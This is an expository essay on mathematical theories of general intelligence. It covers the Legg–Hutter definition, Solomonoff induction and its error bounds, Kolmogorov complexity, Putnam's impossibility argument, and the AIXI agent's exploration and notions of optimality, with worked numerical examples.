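# Mathematical theories of general intelligence and their relation to computer science, economics, cognitive science and ethics

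## What would a mathematical theory of general intelligence have to explain?

A mathematical theory of general intelligence is an attempt to define exactly what it means to learn and act well in a world whose rules are not known in advance. Researchers have worked on such theories since the 1960s, drawing on probability, computer science and the economics of choice. The best developed is universal artificial intelligence, which centres on AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer can run. The guiding definition comes from *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), which condenses a collection of experts' informal definitions into the statement that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

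The "wide range" is the hard part. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with chess. If the rules changed, Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would be useless until people adapted it. Deep Blue's programmers knew the rules and the goal. Except in such special cases, designers do not know in advance what goals a system will have to pursue or what environment it will work in. Hutter took this as the problem to solve in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000).

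### The agent and its environment

Suppose a woman has just moved to a new town and can get to work by bus or by tram, but has no timetable. Each morning she picks one, sees things on the way, such as road works or a crowded platform, and arrives on time or late. In the theory's terms, she is the agent, the town is the environment, and her choice is an action. She then receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. The reward here is a number from 0 for an hour late to 1 for on time. The loop repeats the next morning. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards, uses the same scheme, and control theory uses it with other names for the parts. The scheme does not specify how the agent and the environment work internally.

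Legg and Hutter measure an agent's success by a numerical reward, which lets them give it different goals without using language. Designers could build a goal into the agent, but then it would have no other goal. They could also explain the goal in words, but only to an agent that already understands language. Dog trainers avoid both problems by using treats. The dog always wants more treats, but the trainer can change what it tries to do by changing what earns them. Using reward this way is a strong assumption, because everything that anyone wants from the agent must be expressed as a single number.

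The history is the full record, in order, of the actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy, usually written π, is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or the probabilities of its actions, for every possible history. "Always take the bus" is a policy, and so is "take whichever has been faster on average, but try the other one on Mondays". The environment, written μ, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible percept, given the history and the latest action. Both rules may depend on the whole history, not just the last step. This makes the mathematics much harder, but it seems necessary for describing the real world, where a season ticket bought in January changes what a ride costs in June.

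"Doing well" also needs a definition. Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, compares two agents. A steady agent immediately finds a way to earn 0.5 at every step and sticks to it. An exploring agent spends 90 steps trying things out, at an average of only 0.1, and from then on earns 1 every time. After 100 steps the steady agent is ahead by 50 to 19. After 1,000 steps the exploring agent is ahead by 919 to 500. Which of them is better depends on how much later rewards should count, and the usual way to settle this is discounting, which weights each reward by when it comes. The commonest scheme multiplies a reward *i* steps ahead by γ^i, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, Legg and Hutter calculate, a reward of 0.7 counts as about 0.42 if it lies ten steps ahead and as little more than 0.004 if it lies a hundred steps ahead. The value of a policy in an environment is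 the expected weighted sum,

V = E[γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards, and E stands for the average over all the histories that the policy and the environment could produce together, each counted by its probability. On this measure the exploring agent beats the steady one once γ exceeds about 0.991.

The mathematics does not determine the right discount factor γ. The agent's effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), or 20 steps when γ is 0.95, and for every horizon some task needs a longer one. For example, five moves of foresight are enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. Legg and Hutter also consider weights of 1/i², under which an agent looks further ahead as it gets older, much as people of forty may plan for the next forty years. These weights are attractive, but the mathematics does not determine that choice either.

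An agent that knew the true μ could find its best policy by calculation alone. It would work out the value of each action across the possible futures, assuming that it will choose well afterwards, and take the action with the highest value. Decision theory had dealt with this case long before anyone proposed AIXI. But the newcomer does not know μ, and she learns nothing about the tram on mornings when she takes the bus.

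### Learning which world it is

The theory's tool for learning is Bayes' rule, which turns the weights that hypotheses have before some data come in (the prior) into the weights they should have afterwards (the posterior). For a hypothesis *h* and data *D* it reads

P(h | D) = P(D | h) × P(h) / P(D)

P(h) is the prior and P(h | D) is the posterior. P(D | h) is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. P(D) is the sum of P(D | h) × P(h) over all hypotheses, and dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to 1.

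In Legg's worked example, a coin is either fair or has heads on both sides, each with a prior probability of 1/2. The coin lands heads four times. A fair coin does that with probability 1/16 and a double-headed coin with probability 1. The priors are equal, so the posterior odds are 1 to 16, which gives the fair coin a probability of 1/17 and the double-headed coin 16/17.

A Bayesian mixture predicts the next toss by averaging the predictions of all the hypotheses, each multiplied by its current weight. This gives heads a probability of (1/17 × 1/2) + (16/17 × 1) = 33/34, which leaves 1/34 for tails. A forecaster who used only the likelier hypothesis, that the coin is double-headed, would give tails a probability of zero and so treat it as impossible. If the coin does land tails, the weight of the double-headed hypothesis drops to zero, all the weight moves to the fair coin, and the mixture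 continues to predict sensibly.

Beliefs of this kind directly affect action. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, "one" is the best guess because it wins half the time, while "none" and "two" each win a quarter of the time. But if each coin lands heads more than two-thirds of the time, "two" is the best guess. A good policy is to keep count of the results and switch to "two" when the evidence of such a bias is strong enough.

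The hard part of using Bayes' rule is choosing the prior. Someone who thinks that one coin in a thousand has two heads will, after the same four tosses, put the chance of a double-headed coin at only about 1.6 per cent, and will need ten heads in a row to reach even odds. Bayesians reply, reasonably, that a sensible prior stops mattering once there is plenty of data. With little data it matters a lot, and giving every hypothesis the same weight is not entirely neutral, because the result depends on how the hypotheses are divided. Legg points out that if the options are "biased to heads", "biased to tails" and "fair", equal weights give the fair coin a third, while if the options are "biased" and "fair" they give it a half. Worse, a general agent has infinitely many possible worlds to consider, and equal positive weights on infinitely many hypotheses cannot add up to 1, so some hypotheses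 must get more weight than others.

### Simplicity and surprise, measured in bits

The traditional answer is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people continue the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7 with 9, but Legg gives another formula that fits, 2n − 1 + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4), whose next value is 33. To build the preference for 9 into a theory, one needs a definition of "simple" that does not depend on taste.

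In the theory of computation, a Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape according to a fixed list of rules. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine when given the right program. An ordinary computer would be universal if it had infinite memory and never broke down. The Kolmogorov complexity K of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a chosen universal machine, called the reference machine, print that string and stop.

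The Python instruction `print("01"*500)` prints 1,000 alternating bits, 010101 and so on. It is 15 characters, or 120 bits, long, and three more characters would extend the output to a million bits. By contrast, there are 2^1000 possible records of 1,000 coin flips, but fewer than 2^990 programs shorter than 990 bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one record in a thousand has a program that saves eleven bits or more. For nearly all of them, no program is much shorter than one that contains the whole record and prints it, so K is about 1,000 bits.

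A sequence can look random and still have a small K. In the lecture slides *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter asks how to continue a long run of digits with no visible pattern. The digits are decimals of π, so a short program generates them, and anyone who recognises them will confidently answer 5. Counting frequencies alone suggests a chance of one in ten for each digit.

K has two defects. First, it depends on the reference machine. One universal machine can run another's programs through an interpreter, so changing the machine alters K by at most the length of an interpreter, whatever the string. This difference hardly matters for very long strings, but for short ones the interpreter may be longer than the string itself. Second, no program can compute K for every string. To be certain that no shorter program prints a given string, we would have to know which of the shorter programs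 will ever finish, and there is no general method for finding that out. File compression programs can give an upper estimate of K, but they can't guarantee that no shorter program exists.

Predictions can also be scored in bits. If a forecaster gave probability *p* to what then happened, the log loss is −log₂ p. Giving each side of a fair coin probability 1/2 results in a loss of exactly 1 bit per toss. The mixture above gave heads probability 33/34, so it loses about 0.04 bits if heads comes up and about 5.1 bits if tails does. The forecaster who gave tails no chance has an infinite loss if tails comes up. Losses add up over a sequence, and standard coding methods can turn any predictor into a compressor whose files are about as long as its total log loss. Predicting well and compressing well are therefore nearly equivalent.

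Log loss also shows why mixtures are a safe way to predict. The mixture of the two coin hypotheses gives any sequence at least half the probability that either hypothesis gives it, and halving a probability adds one bit to the loss. So even after a million tosses, the mixture's total loss is at most one bit more than that of the better hypothesis.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the expected extra loss from predicting with the wrong probabilities. If μ is the true distribution and ν the one used for predicting, it is the sum over all outcomes *x* of μ(x) × log₂(μ(x)/ν(x)). Suppose a coin lands heads three times in four and a forecaster treats it as fair. The forecaster's loss is 1 bit per toss, while someone with the true probabilities would average 0.81 bits. The divergence is the difference, 0.19 bits per toss, or about 190 bits over 1,000 tosses. It is zero only when the two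 distributions agree, and it is not symmetrical. Treating a fair coin as one that lands heads three times in four gives a divergence of 0.21 bits per toss. Solomonoff induction predicts with a mixture of all computable hypotheses and gives the simpler ones more weight. It can relate the complexity of a hypothesis to the loss from bad predictions because both are measured in bits.

### Three things a theory might be for

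People want different things from a theory of intelligence. Some want it to define ideal behaviour, meaning what an agent should do given its observations and goals. Others want it to describe actual human or animal minds. Engineers want to know what to build. A definition of ideal behaviour is judged by its theorems and by whether its assumptions are convincing, a description of minds by experiments, and engineering advice by whether the resulting machine works.

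Most of these theories study ideal rather than human intelligence. Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) classifies research on intelligence by whether it concerns thinking or acting and whether its standard is human or rational, and places universal artificial intelligence with the study of rational action. Hutter expects any model of human intelligence to be messy, but thinks ideal rational behaviour can be stated completely in formal terms. This explains the claim that AIXI "solves" the problem of AI, which can otherwise sound absurd. In Hutter's 2000 paper, a formal solution means a rigorous definition that uniquely specifies the answer, not a program that anyone could run.

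AIXI can't be built as specified because it is incomputable, but that doesn't refute it as an ideal. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI might develop beyond human level, compares the theory with thermodynamics, which doesn't provide a recipe for a modern combustion engine. The comparison is perhaps a little generous, because engineers can use thermodynamics to calculate an efficiency limit and compare a real engine with it, whereas nobody can compute AIXI's performance in the same way.

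In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), Solomonoff assigned prior probabilities to sequences of symbols according to the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine produce them. The Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov independently reached similar ideas. According to the memorial article *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, Solomonoff's work apparently drew little attention until Kolmogorov began referring to it in 1968, and by then the measure of complexity had become known by Kolmogorov's name. In 2000 Hutter combined Solomonoff's theory of prediction with sequential decision theory, the mathematics of choosing well over many steps, to define the agent now known as AIXI, which he treated fully in the book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005). Legg, Hutter's doctoral student and later a co-founder of DeepMind, worked with him on the Legg–Hutter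 score, a measure of how well an agent does across all computable environments. They described it briefly in 2005 and at length in the 2007 paper. *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024), a textbook for advanced undergraduates, collects the next two decades of results and adds approximations that a computer can run.

Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, acknowledge that developers built the strongest AI systems of 2026 mostly without this theory. It is therefore an open question whether the theory can explain why those systems work.

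## How can a machine learn any computable pattern from data alone?

Solomonoff's method predicts with a Bayesian mixture of all computable hypotheses, giving more weight to simpler ones. The learner sees a sequence of bits, assigns a probability to the next one, observes it, and repeats. Its predictions don't affect later bits, so its problem is easier than that of an agent whose actions affect what happens next.

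The method combines a principle from the Greek philosopher Epicurus with Occam's razor. Epicurus taught that we should keep every theory that is consistent with the observations. An example in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) shows why this isn't enough. A watch shows 1 pm. It may be right, it may be two hours slow and the time is really 3 pm, or it may be 10 am and a friend has put the watch forward as a joke. All three theories fit, and someone who believed them equally couldn't use the watch to tell the time. Occam's razor favors the simpler theories, and the method makes this preference exact by measuring simplicity by program length.

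### Two definitions of the prior

Imagine a universal machine that takes coin flips as its input. It reads them one at a time and can't erase anything it has printed. Solomonoff's prior probability of a string x, written M(x), is the probability that the machine's output begins with x. Any particular program of ℓ bits turns up at the start of the coin flips with probability 2^(−ℓ), so

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

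where the sum runs over all programs p whose output begins with x. To avoid double counting, each program ends at the last bit that the machine reads before it finishes printing x. Short programs contribute most, but a string also gains probability if many different programs produce it.

The other definition starts from hypotheses. A hypothesis ν gives a probability ν(x) to every string x, and K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that computes those probabilities. The mixture is

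ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(x)

with the sum over all hypotheses. The weights must not add up to more than 1, and they don't if no program is the beginning of another. Coin flips can then start with only one of the programs, so the probabilities of the programs can't exceed 1 in total. Under the plain definition of K, without this condition, such sums are infinite, according to *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026).

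The two definitions agree up to a constant factor. Some programs in the first sum begin with a description of a hypothesis ν and then use the remaining coin flips to draw a sequence at random from ν. The description comes up with probability 2^(−K(ν)), and the sequence then begins with x with probability ν(x). The product of these two probabilities is ν's term in the second sum.

M is a semimeasure, which means that the probabilities it assigns to the possible continuations of a string can add up to less than the probability of the string itself. This happens because some programs stop printing but never halt. For example, suppose a toy machine reads two random bits. On 00 it prints zeros for ever, on 01 it prints ones for ever, and on 10 it alternates 0 and 1. On 11 it prints a single 0 and then computes for ever without printing anything more. Its output begins with 0 with probability 3/4,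 but it begins with 00 and with 01 with probability only 1/4 each. The remaining 1/4 is the probability of the input 11, which never produces a second digit.

No general method can identify every program that stalls, so there is no general way to leave them all out. Solomonoff considered a mixture of exactly the computable probability distributions, but noted that this mixture is incomputable. Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov, later admitted the stalling programs too. A computer can list this larger class, and it can approximate M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−ℓ) whenever one of them prints x. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, regards semimeasures as mainly a formal device for making this kind of approximation possible. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, describes a drawback of semimeasures. If someone's probabilities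 don't add up correctly, a bookmaker can offer them a set of bets that loses whatever happens. Rescaling the probabilities solves that problem, but then no program can approximate them steadily from below.

### A worked example

Suppose the reference machine has a one-bit instruction that means "copy the rest of the input to the output", and that its shortest program for alternating 0 and 1 is ten bits long. If the input is a series of coin flips, the copying instruction outputs a fair coin's sequence. The fair coin therefore has prior weight 1/2, and alternation has 2^(−10). We ignore the other hypotheses, which share the remaining weight.

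Now the data come in as 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. The fair coin gives any n bits a probability of 2^(−n), while alternation gives these n bits a probability of 1. The odds in favour of alternation are

2^(−10) / (2^(−1) × 2^(−n)) = 2^(n−9) to 1.

| Alternating bits seen | Odds for alternation | Probability that the next bit fits the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 512 | 0.501 |
| 5 | 1 to 16 | 0.529 |
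| 9 | 1 to 1 | 0.750 |
| 12 | 8 to 1 | 0.944 |
| 19 | 1,024 to 1 | 0.9995 |

Program lengths give the same turning point. A program that copies n bits literally is n + 1 bits long, so it is as long as the alternation program at n = 9 and longer for any larger n. If the twentieth bit breaks the pattern, probability shifts from alternation to the fair coin, as it did from the double-headed coin, and to any hypothesis in the full mixture that allowed for a break at that point.

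### Why the total error is finite

Let μ be the distribution that really produces the data, and let w be its prior weight in the mixture ξ. Since ξ(x) is a sum of terms that are never negative, and w × μ(x) is one of them,

ξ(x) ≥ w × μ(x) for every string x.

The whole proof follows from this property, called dominance. Dividing and taking logarithms gives log₂(μ(x)/ξ(x)) ≤ log₂(1/w). The average of the left side over all strings of length n, weighted by their true probabilities, is the KL divergence over n steps. So the divergence is at most log₂(1/w) bits. This bound doesn't depend on n, so it also holds over an infinite future.

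The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its successive symbols, so its logarithm is a sum, and the total divergence is the sum of the expected divergences at each step. What remains is to turn divergence into ordinary forecasting error. The squared error of a forecast is the sum, over the possible next symbols, of the squared difference between the true and the predicted probability. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, take the last step from the textbook by Hutter, Quarel and Catt: total expected squared error is at most ln 2 times the total divergence in bits. Therefore

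total expected squared error ≤ ln 2 × log₂(1/w) = ln(1/w).

With Solomonoff's weights, this limit is K(μ) × ln 2. For alternation, with w = 2^(−10), it is about 6.9 over an infinite future. The actual total in the two-hypothesis example is only about 4.0, nearly all of it from the first dozen bits.

An infinite sum of squared errors can stay finite only if the errors shrink towards zero, so the forecasts converge to the true probabilities, except on a set of sequences with probability zero. The bound on the sum also limits how often large errors occur. A forecast that is off by 0.1 on each of two symbols has a squared error of 0.02, so a learner whose total squared error is at most 6.9 makes, on average, no more than about 347 forecasts that bad.

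*Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* gives a simpler argument that limits the number of wrong guesses when the sequence follows a fixed rule with no randomness. If the learner always guesses the symbol it considers most likely, then each time it is wrong, it gave the right symbol a probability of at most 1/2, which adds at least one bit of log loss. The total log loss on the alternating sequence is at most ten bits, so the learner makes at most ten wrong guesses, however long the sequence runs.

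Solomonoff gave the first such error bound 14 years after proposing the method, according to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) shows that any other weights a short program can compute improve the bound by at most a constant, and that for most environments a number of errors proportional to K(μ) is unavoidable.

### What the theorem assumes

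The theorem requires that μ be one of the hypotheses in the mixture, which means that some program can compute the probabilities of the data. Unlike many results in statistics, it doesn't require the observations to be independent or the rule to stay the same over time. But computability is still a substantial assumption. Sterkenburg repeats the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that nature, as far as anyone knows, is not subject to the computational limits of statisticians.

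A related result does not assume that the data come from a computable source. Dominance holds for every hypothesis in the mixture, true or not, so on any sequence the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most log₂(1/w), where w is now that predictor's weight. Solomonoff's method may still predict badly if the world is incomputable, but no computable predictor can beat it by more than this fixed number of bits. For example, if a coin's bias is an incomputable number, a computable method can predict well by estimating the bias from frequencies, and M does about as well.

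The bound also does not specify when the errors will happen. Hutter imagines a sequence that repeats one complex picture whose shortest description is a million bits long. The theorem guarantees fewer than about a million errors, which is useless once the picture has appeared twice. A separate bound on future errors handles this case. It depends on how much information about μ is missing from the past data, and very little is missing after the first picture.

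Some of the permitted errors are odd. After n sunrises, M assigns a probability of roughly 2^(−K(n)) to the sun not rising the next day, which is larger when n has a short description. M therefore assigns a higher probability to a missed sunrise on day 2^20 than on a day whose number is about as large but takes longer to describe. Hutter admits that this looks strange but doesn't find it absurd, since people expected computers to fail on 1 January 2000.

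### How much the reference machine matters

On most machines, "print 0 for ever" is a shorter program than "print ten zeros, then print 1 for ever". In Python, for example, the first takes two lines and the second needs a counter. But someone could build a universal machine on which the second is shorter. Neth calls such machines "gruesome", after the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue", which applies to things that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. After ten zeros, both programs fit the data perfectly, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative weights unchanged. Only the choice of machine determines which of their predictions for the next bit is more probable.

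The usual reply is the invariance theorem. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

Here c is at most the length of an interpreter, as before. For the same reason, each machine's prior gives every string at least 2^(−c) times the probability the other's prior gives it. Changing the machine can therefore add at most c bits to the total log loss, even over an infinite sequence.

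For short data, c bits can be decisive. If the interpreter is 1,000 bits long, the weight of alternation may fall from 2^(−10) to 2^(−1010). If the fair coin keeps its weight of 1/2, the odds are then even after 1,009 alternating bits instead of nine. Sterkenburg points out that how reassuring the theorem is depends on whether we choose the machines or the sequence first. For two fixed machines, the complexities per symbol converge as the sequence grows, but if we fix the sequence first and then look for a machine, the difference can be as large as we like.

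Defenders of the method also appeal to convergence. Any two Solomonoff priors dominate each other, so by a theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins their forecasts almost surely merge as data accumulate. Hutter accepts that forecasts for sequences shorter than a typical interpreter can be arbitrary, and recommends putting existing scientific knowledge in front of the new data so that the whole string is long. This sensible advice probably deals with most machines that anyone would propose, but it works only if the interpreter is short compared with that knowledge, and the theory doesn't specify which machines are reasonable. A bad machine can do more harm to an agent that chooses its own actions, because the agent may never collect the data that would correct for it.

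### Can a learner that runs on a computer be universal?

Nobody can run Solomonoff's method exactly, because M is incomputable. Solomonoff thought it could still serve as a "gold standard" for practical methods. File compressors and time-limited searches for short programs are rough approximations to it. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* describes how to predict sequences efficiently if it is feasible to estimate a time-limited version of Kolmogorov complexity.

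In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument that limits what any approximation can achieve. He was attacking Rudolf Carnap's project of a formal logic of induction, but the argument applies to every computable predictor. For any such predictor, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of 1/2 or less. The sequence is computable because the predictor is. Yet the predictor loses at least one bit at every step, so it never does better than random guessing.

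Laplace's rule, for example, sets the probability that the next bit is 1 at (number of ones so far + 1) / (number of bits so far + 2). To defeat it, we always choose the bit with the lower probability, and choose 0 when there is a tie. After a first bit of 0, the probability of a 1 is 1/3, so the next bit is 1. The probability is then 1/2, so the next bit is 0. It then becomes 2/5, so the next bit is 1. The resulting sequence is 0101…, which the mixture above learned in about a dozen steps. Adding alternation to the predictor's hypotheses would fix this failure, but another sequence would defeat the improved predictor.

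Sterkenburg reads Putnam's argument as a conflict between two reasonable demands: a universal method should learn every computable pattern, and it should itself be computable. Levin's semimeasures do not fully resolve this conflict. The class of semimeasures that a program can approximate from below does contain a mixture, M, that dominates the whole class. But a forecast from M is a ratio, M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1. As the computation runs, the approximations to M(x1) and M(x) only rise, but their ratio can rise or fall, so this procedure does not approximate the forecast from below.

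Sterkenburg shows that no program can approximate the predictor's forecasts from below. If one could, a second program could use it to generate a sequence that the predictor fails to learn. The second program outputs ones until the approximation shows that the predictor assigns another 1 a probability above 1/2, then outputs a 0, and repeats. Each run of ones must end, because an endless run would be computable and the predictor would learn it. The resulting sequence is therefore computable, but the predictor assigns a probability above 1/2 to a 1 just before every 0, so its forecasts never converge to the correct ones. This contradicts the convergence theorem.

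The only remaining option is approximation in the limit, where the user never knows how good the current estimate is. In practice, the user must eventually stop computing and make a forecast. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the whole procedure is computable and Putnam's argument applies to it. Sterkenburg concludes that no universal prediction method exists, and that it is more useful to ask which assumptions a learning method makes and when they suit the data.

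Neth adds that this undermines the reply about reference machines. Exact Solomonoff priors converge because none of them rules out anything that another allows. Computable approximations lack this guarantee, since each gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Two approximations may rule out different sequences, and could then disagree forever on the same data. A defender who turns to approximations because the exact priors are unusable therefore can't assume that the approximations also converge.

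I find the impossibility proof convincing, but its practical consequences are milder than they may seem. If a predictor can learn every sequence produced by programs up to some size and running time, any sequence that defeats it must come from a larger or slower program. The predictor could therefore still be extremely general, though not universal. Li and Teng's results give a more practical reason for caution, because they show that even a good approximation can do much worse than the exact mixture in environments to which the prior gives little weight.

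### Does the theory justify Occam's razor?

In the eighteenth century David Hume argued that any justification of induction must itself rely on induction. The convergence theorem does not escape this circle or independently support Occam's razor. Its error limit, K(μ) × ln 2, is smaller when the truth is simpler, but only because the prior favours simple hypotheses. A learner whose prior gave weight 1/2 to some hypothesis a million bits long would learn that one just as fast. Favouring simplicity therefore helps if the world is simple, but expecting a simple world because it has been simple so far again relies on induction.

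Sterkenburg goes further and doubts that the theorem depends on simplicity. The proof relies only on dominance, which any mixture has if it gives every hypothesis some weight. The same class of priors can arise from inputs other than fair coin flips, and then the direct link between short programs and high probability disappears. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) identifies predictors that have the same optimality properties but are not Solomonoff priors.

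Occam's razor can still be defended in a weaker form. Because the weights add up to at most 1, no more than 1,024 hypotheses can have a weight of 2^(−10) or more. Any learner that rules nothing out must therefore treat nearly all hypotheses as very improbable. Hutter's comparison with other computable weights makes 2^(−K) a cautious choice, since it requires at most a constant number of extra bits. This argument doesn't assume that the world is simple, but it also doesn't determine which hypotheses deserve the high weights, because that still depends on the reference machine.

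### Program length and statistical models

Statisticians often work with models that have continuous parameters, such as the bias of a coin or the weights of a neural network, and they have other measures of simplicity. In *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, Troiani and Murfet (2026) prove a connection between one of these measures and Solomonoff's prior.

Their starting point is the Bayesian evidence Z, which is the probability that a model gives to n observations, averaged over the prior on its parameters. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes how Z behaves as n grows. Under certain conditions,

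−ln Z = nL + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + a remainder that stays bounded in probability.

Here L is the average log loss of the best parameter setting, in natural logarithms, and λ is the learning coefficient. Both λ and the whole number m come from the geometry of the best-fitting parameter settings. In a regular model, where the standard statistical approximations work, λ is half the number of parameters. In a singular model, where many settings can make the same predictions, λ can be smaller, so it acts as a count of the parameters that effectively matter.

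M is a sum over separate programs, while Z is an integral over a continuous space. Troiani and Murfet connect them by constructing a single program that works for every n. It uses random bits to pick a small region of the parameter space, prints an observation drawn from the model at the region's centre, then picks a smaller region inside the first one and continues. By step t the region is so small that using its centre changes the logarithm of the observation's probability by at most 1/t². These changes add up to at most π²/6 over an infinite sequence, so the program's output has the same probability as under Z to within a factor of about 5.2. Since this program is one of those in M, dominance gives

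−ln M(data) ≤ nL + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + a remainder that stays bounded in probability.

The remainder includes the length of the program that describes the model. For a regular model with ten parameters, λ is 5 and m is 1. Going from a thousand to a million observations adds about 35 nats (50 bits) to the λ ln n term, which is tiny compared with a million observations.

The result is only an upper limit. If the data have a much shorter description that the model doesn't capture, as the digits of π do, M will assign them a far higher probability than the formula gives. The proof also requires a bounded parameter space and probabilities that never come too close to zero, and the formula with λ applies to independent observations from a fixed distribution. Under those conditions, it shows that Solomonoff's prior does at least as well as Bayesian learning with any such model, up to a constant.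 It doesn't show that training a neural network approximates either of them.

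## What does the ideal agent AIXI do, and in what sense is it optimal?

AIXI extends Solomonoff's method from predicting to choosing actions. Its hypotheses describe an environment rather than a sequence, and each is a program that reads the agent's actions and prints percepts. AIXI mixes all such programs as Solomonoff's method does, and takes the actions that maximise expected reward in the mixture. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, called the theory parameter-free and argued that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. Later results have weakened that claim, mostly because an agent that chooses its actions also chooses which data it sees.

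### The equation, read from the inside out

Suppose the agent acts for m steps in all and has reached step k. Let a stand for an action, e for a percept and r for the reward that the percept contains. In the form that Hutter (2009) uses in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, AIXI's next action is

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(eₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(eₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

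The symbol in round brackets after each max or Σ shows what it ranges over. The last sum covers every program q that prints the percepts e₁ to eₘ on the reference machine when it reads the actions a₁ to aₘ. ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits. Each program must print each percept before it reads the next action, so later actions can't change earlier percepts.

The percepts before step k have already happened, so a program that outputs different percepts for those steps contributes nothing. For the commuter who is new in town, a program in which the tram is always on time is excluded after the first late tram. The remaining programs determine the weight of each possible future.

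The square brackets hold the total reward along one such future. The calculation works backwards from the last step. For each possible last action, it averages the total over the percepts that could follow, using the weights, and keeps the action with the highest average. It does the same for step m − 1, assuming the best choice at step m, and continues back to the present step, where "arg max" returns the best action rather than its value. The agent controls its actions but not its percepts, so the formula maximizes over actions and sums over percepts.

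After each action, AIXI receives a percept, discards the programs that predicted something else, and repeats the calculation. This is how it learns, so the equation has no separate term for learning. Dividing the remaining programs' weights by their total would turn them into posterior probabilities, but the divisor is the same for every action and doesn't affect the choice.

As with M, the probabilities of the next percepts can add up to less than 1. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, mention that the missing probability can be interpreted as the chance that the environment ends or the agent dies. This missing probability adds nothing to the expected reward, though *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to more general utility functions.

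### Why AIXI explores, and when it doesn't

A gambling machine has two arms. The safe arm always pays 0.5. The risky arm either always pays 1, with probability 0.3, or always pays 0, with probability 0.7. A single pull of the risky arm has an expected payoff of 0.3, so an agent with one step left should take the safe arm.

With three steps left the answer changes. If the agent tries the risky arm and it pays 1, the agent knows which kind of arm it is, stays with it, and collects 3 in total. If the arm pays 0, the agent goes back to the safe arm for the other two steps and collects 1. The average is 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6, which is better than the 1.5 from playing safe throughout. With m steps left, trying the risky arm first is worth

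0.3m + 0.7 × 0.5(m − 1) = 0.65m − 0.35

and the safe arm is worth 0.5m.

| Steps left | Try the risky arm first | Always take the safe arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.60 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 6.15 | 5.00 |

So the agent explores when m is at least 3, and it does so immediately because each safe pull before the experiment reduces its total reward by 0.15 on average. Designers of practical learning systems often add a novelty bonus to make them explore. AIXI doesn't need one because its planning calculation already counts the later rewards that information makes possible.

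By the same arithmetic, if the risky arm is the good kind with probability p, trying it increases expected reward only when m is greater than (1 − p)/p. With geometric discounting by a constant factor γ, the effective horizon replaces m. For γ = 0.95 that is 20 steps, so p must be above 1/21. An agent that starts with p = 1/1000 never pulls the risky arm, so it gets no evidence about it and never revises p. If the arm does give a reward of 1, the agent gets half the reward it could have, forever.

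A pure predictor with the same prior would lose only about ten bits before it settled on the truth, because it would receive the evidence whatever it predicted. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, point out that a Bayesian agent can also miss the best behaviour when it considers only finitely many deterministic environments and gives each a positive weight.

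### What "optimal" can mean

Researchers have used "optimal" for several properties. In the table, value covers rewards from the current step onward, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the last column applies to the class of all computable environments.

| Property | What it requires | Does AIXI have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | The highest value in the mixture ξ | Yes, by definition |
| Pareto-optimal | No other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in one | Yes, but so does every policy |
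| Self-optimising | The value approaches the best possible in every environment, even if another policy chose the past actions | No, and no policy does |
| Strongly asymptotically optimal | The value approaches the best possible in every environment, along the agent's own history | No |
| Weakly asymptotically optimal | The average shortfall from the best possible value goes to zero | No |

AIXI is defined by its Bayes-optimality. As Genewein and colleagues note, no agent achieves a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. But this compares agents using AIXI's own prior, and doesn't guarantee that AIXI will do well in the environment it actually faces.

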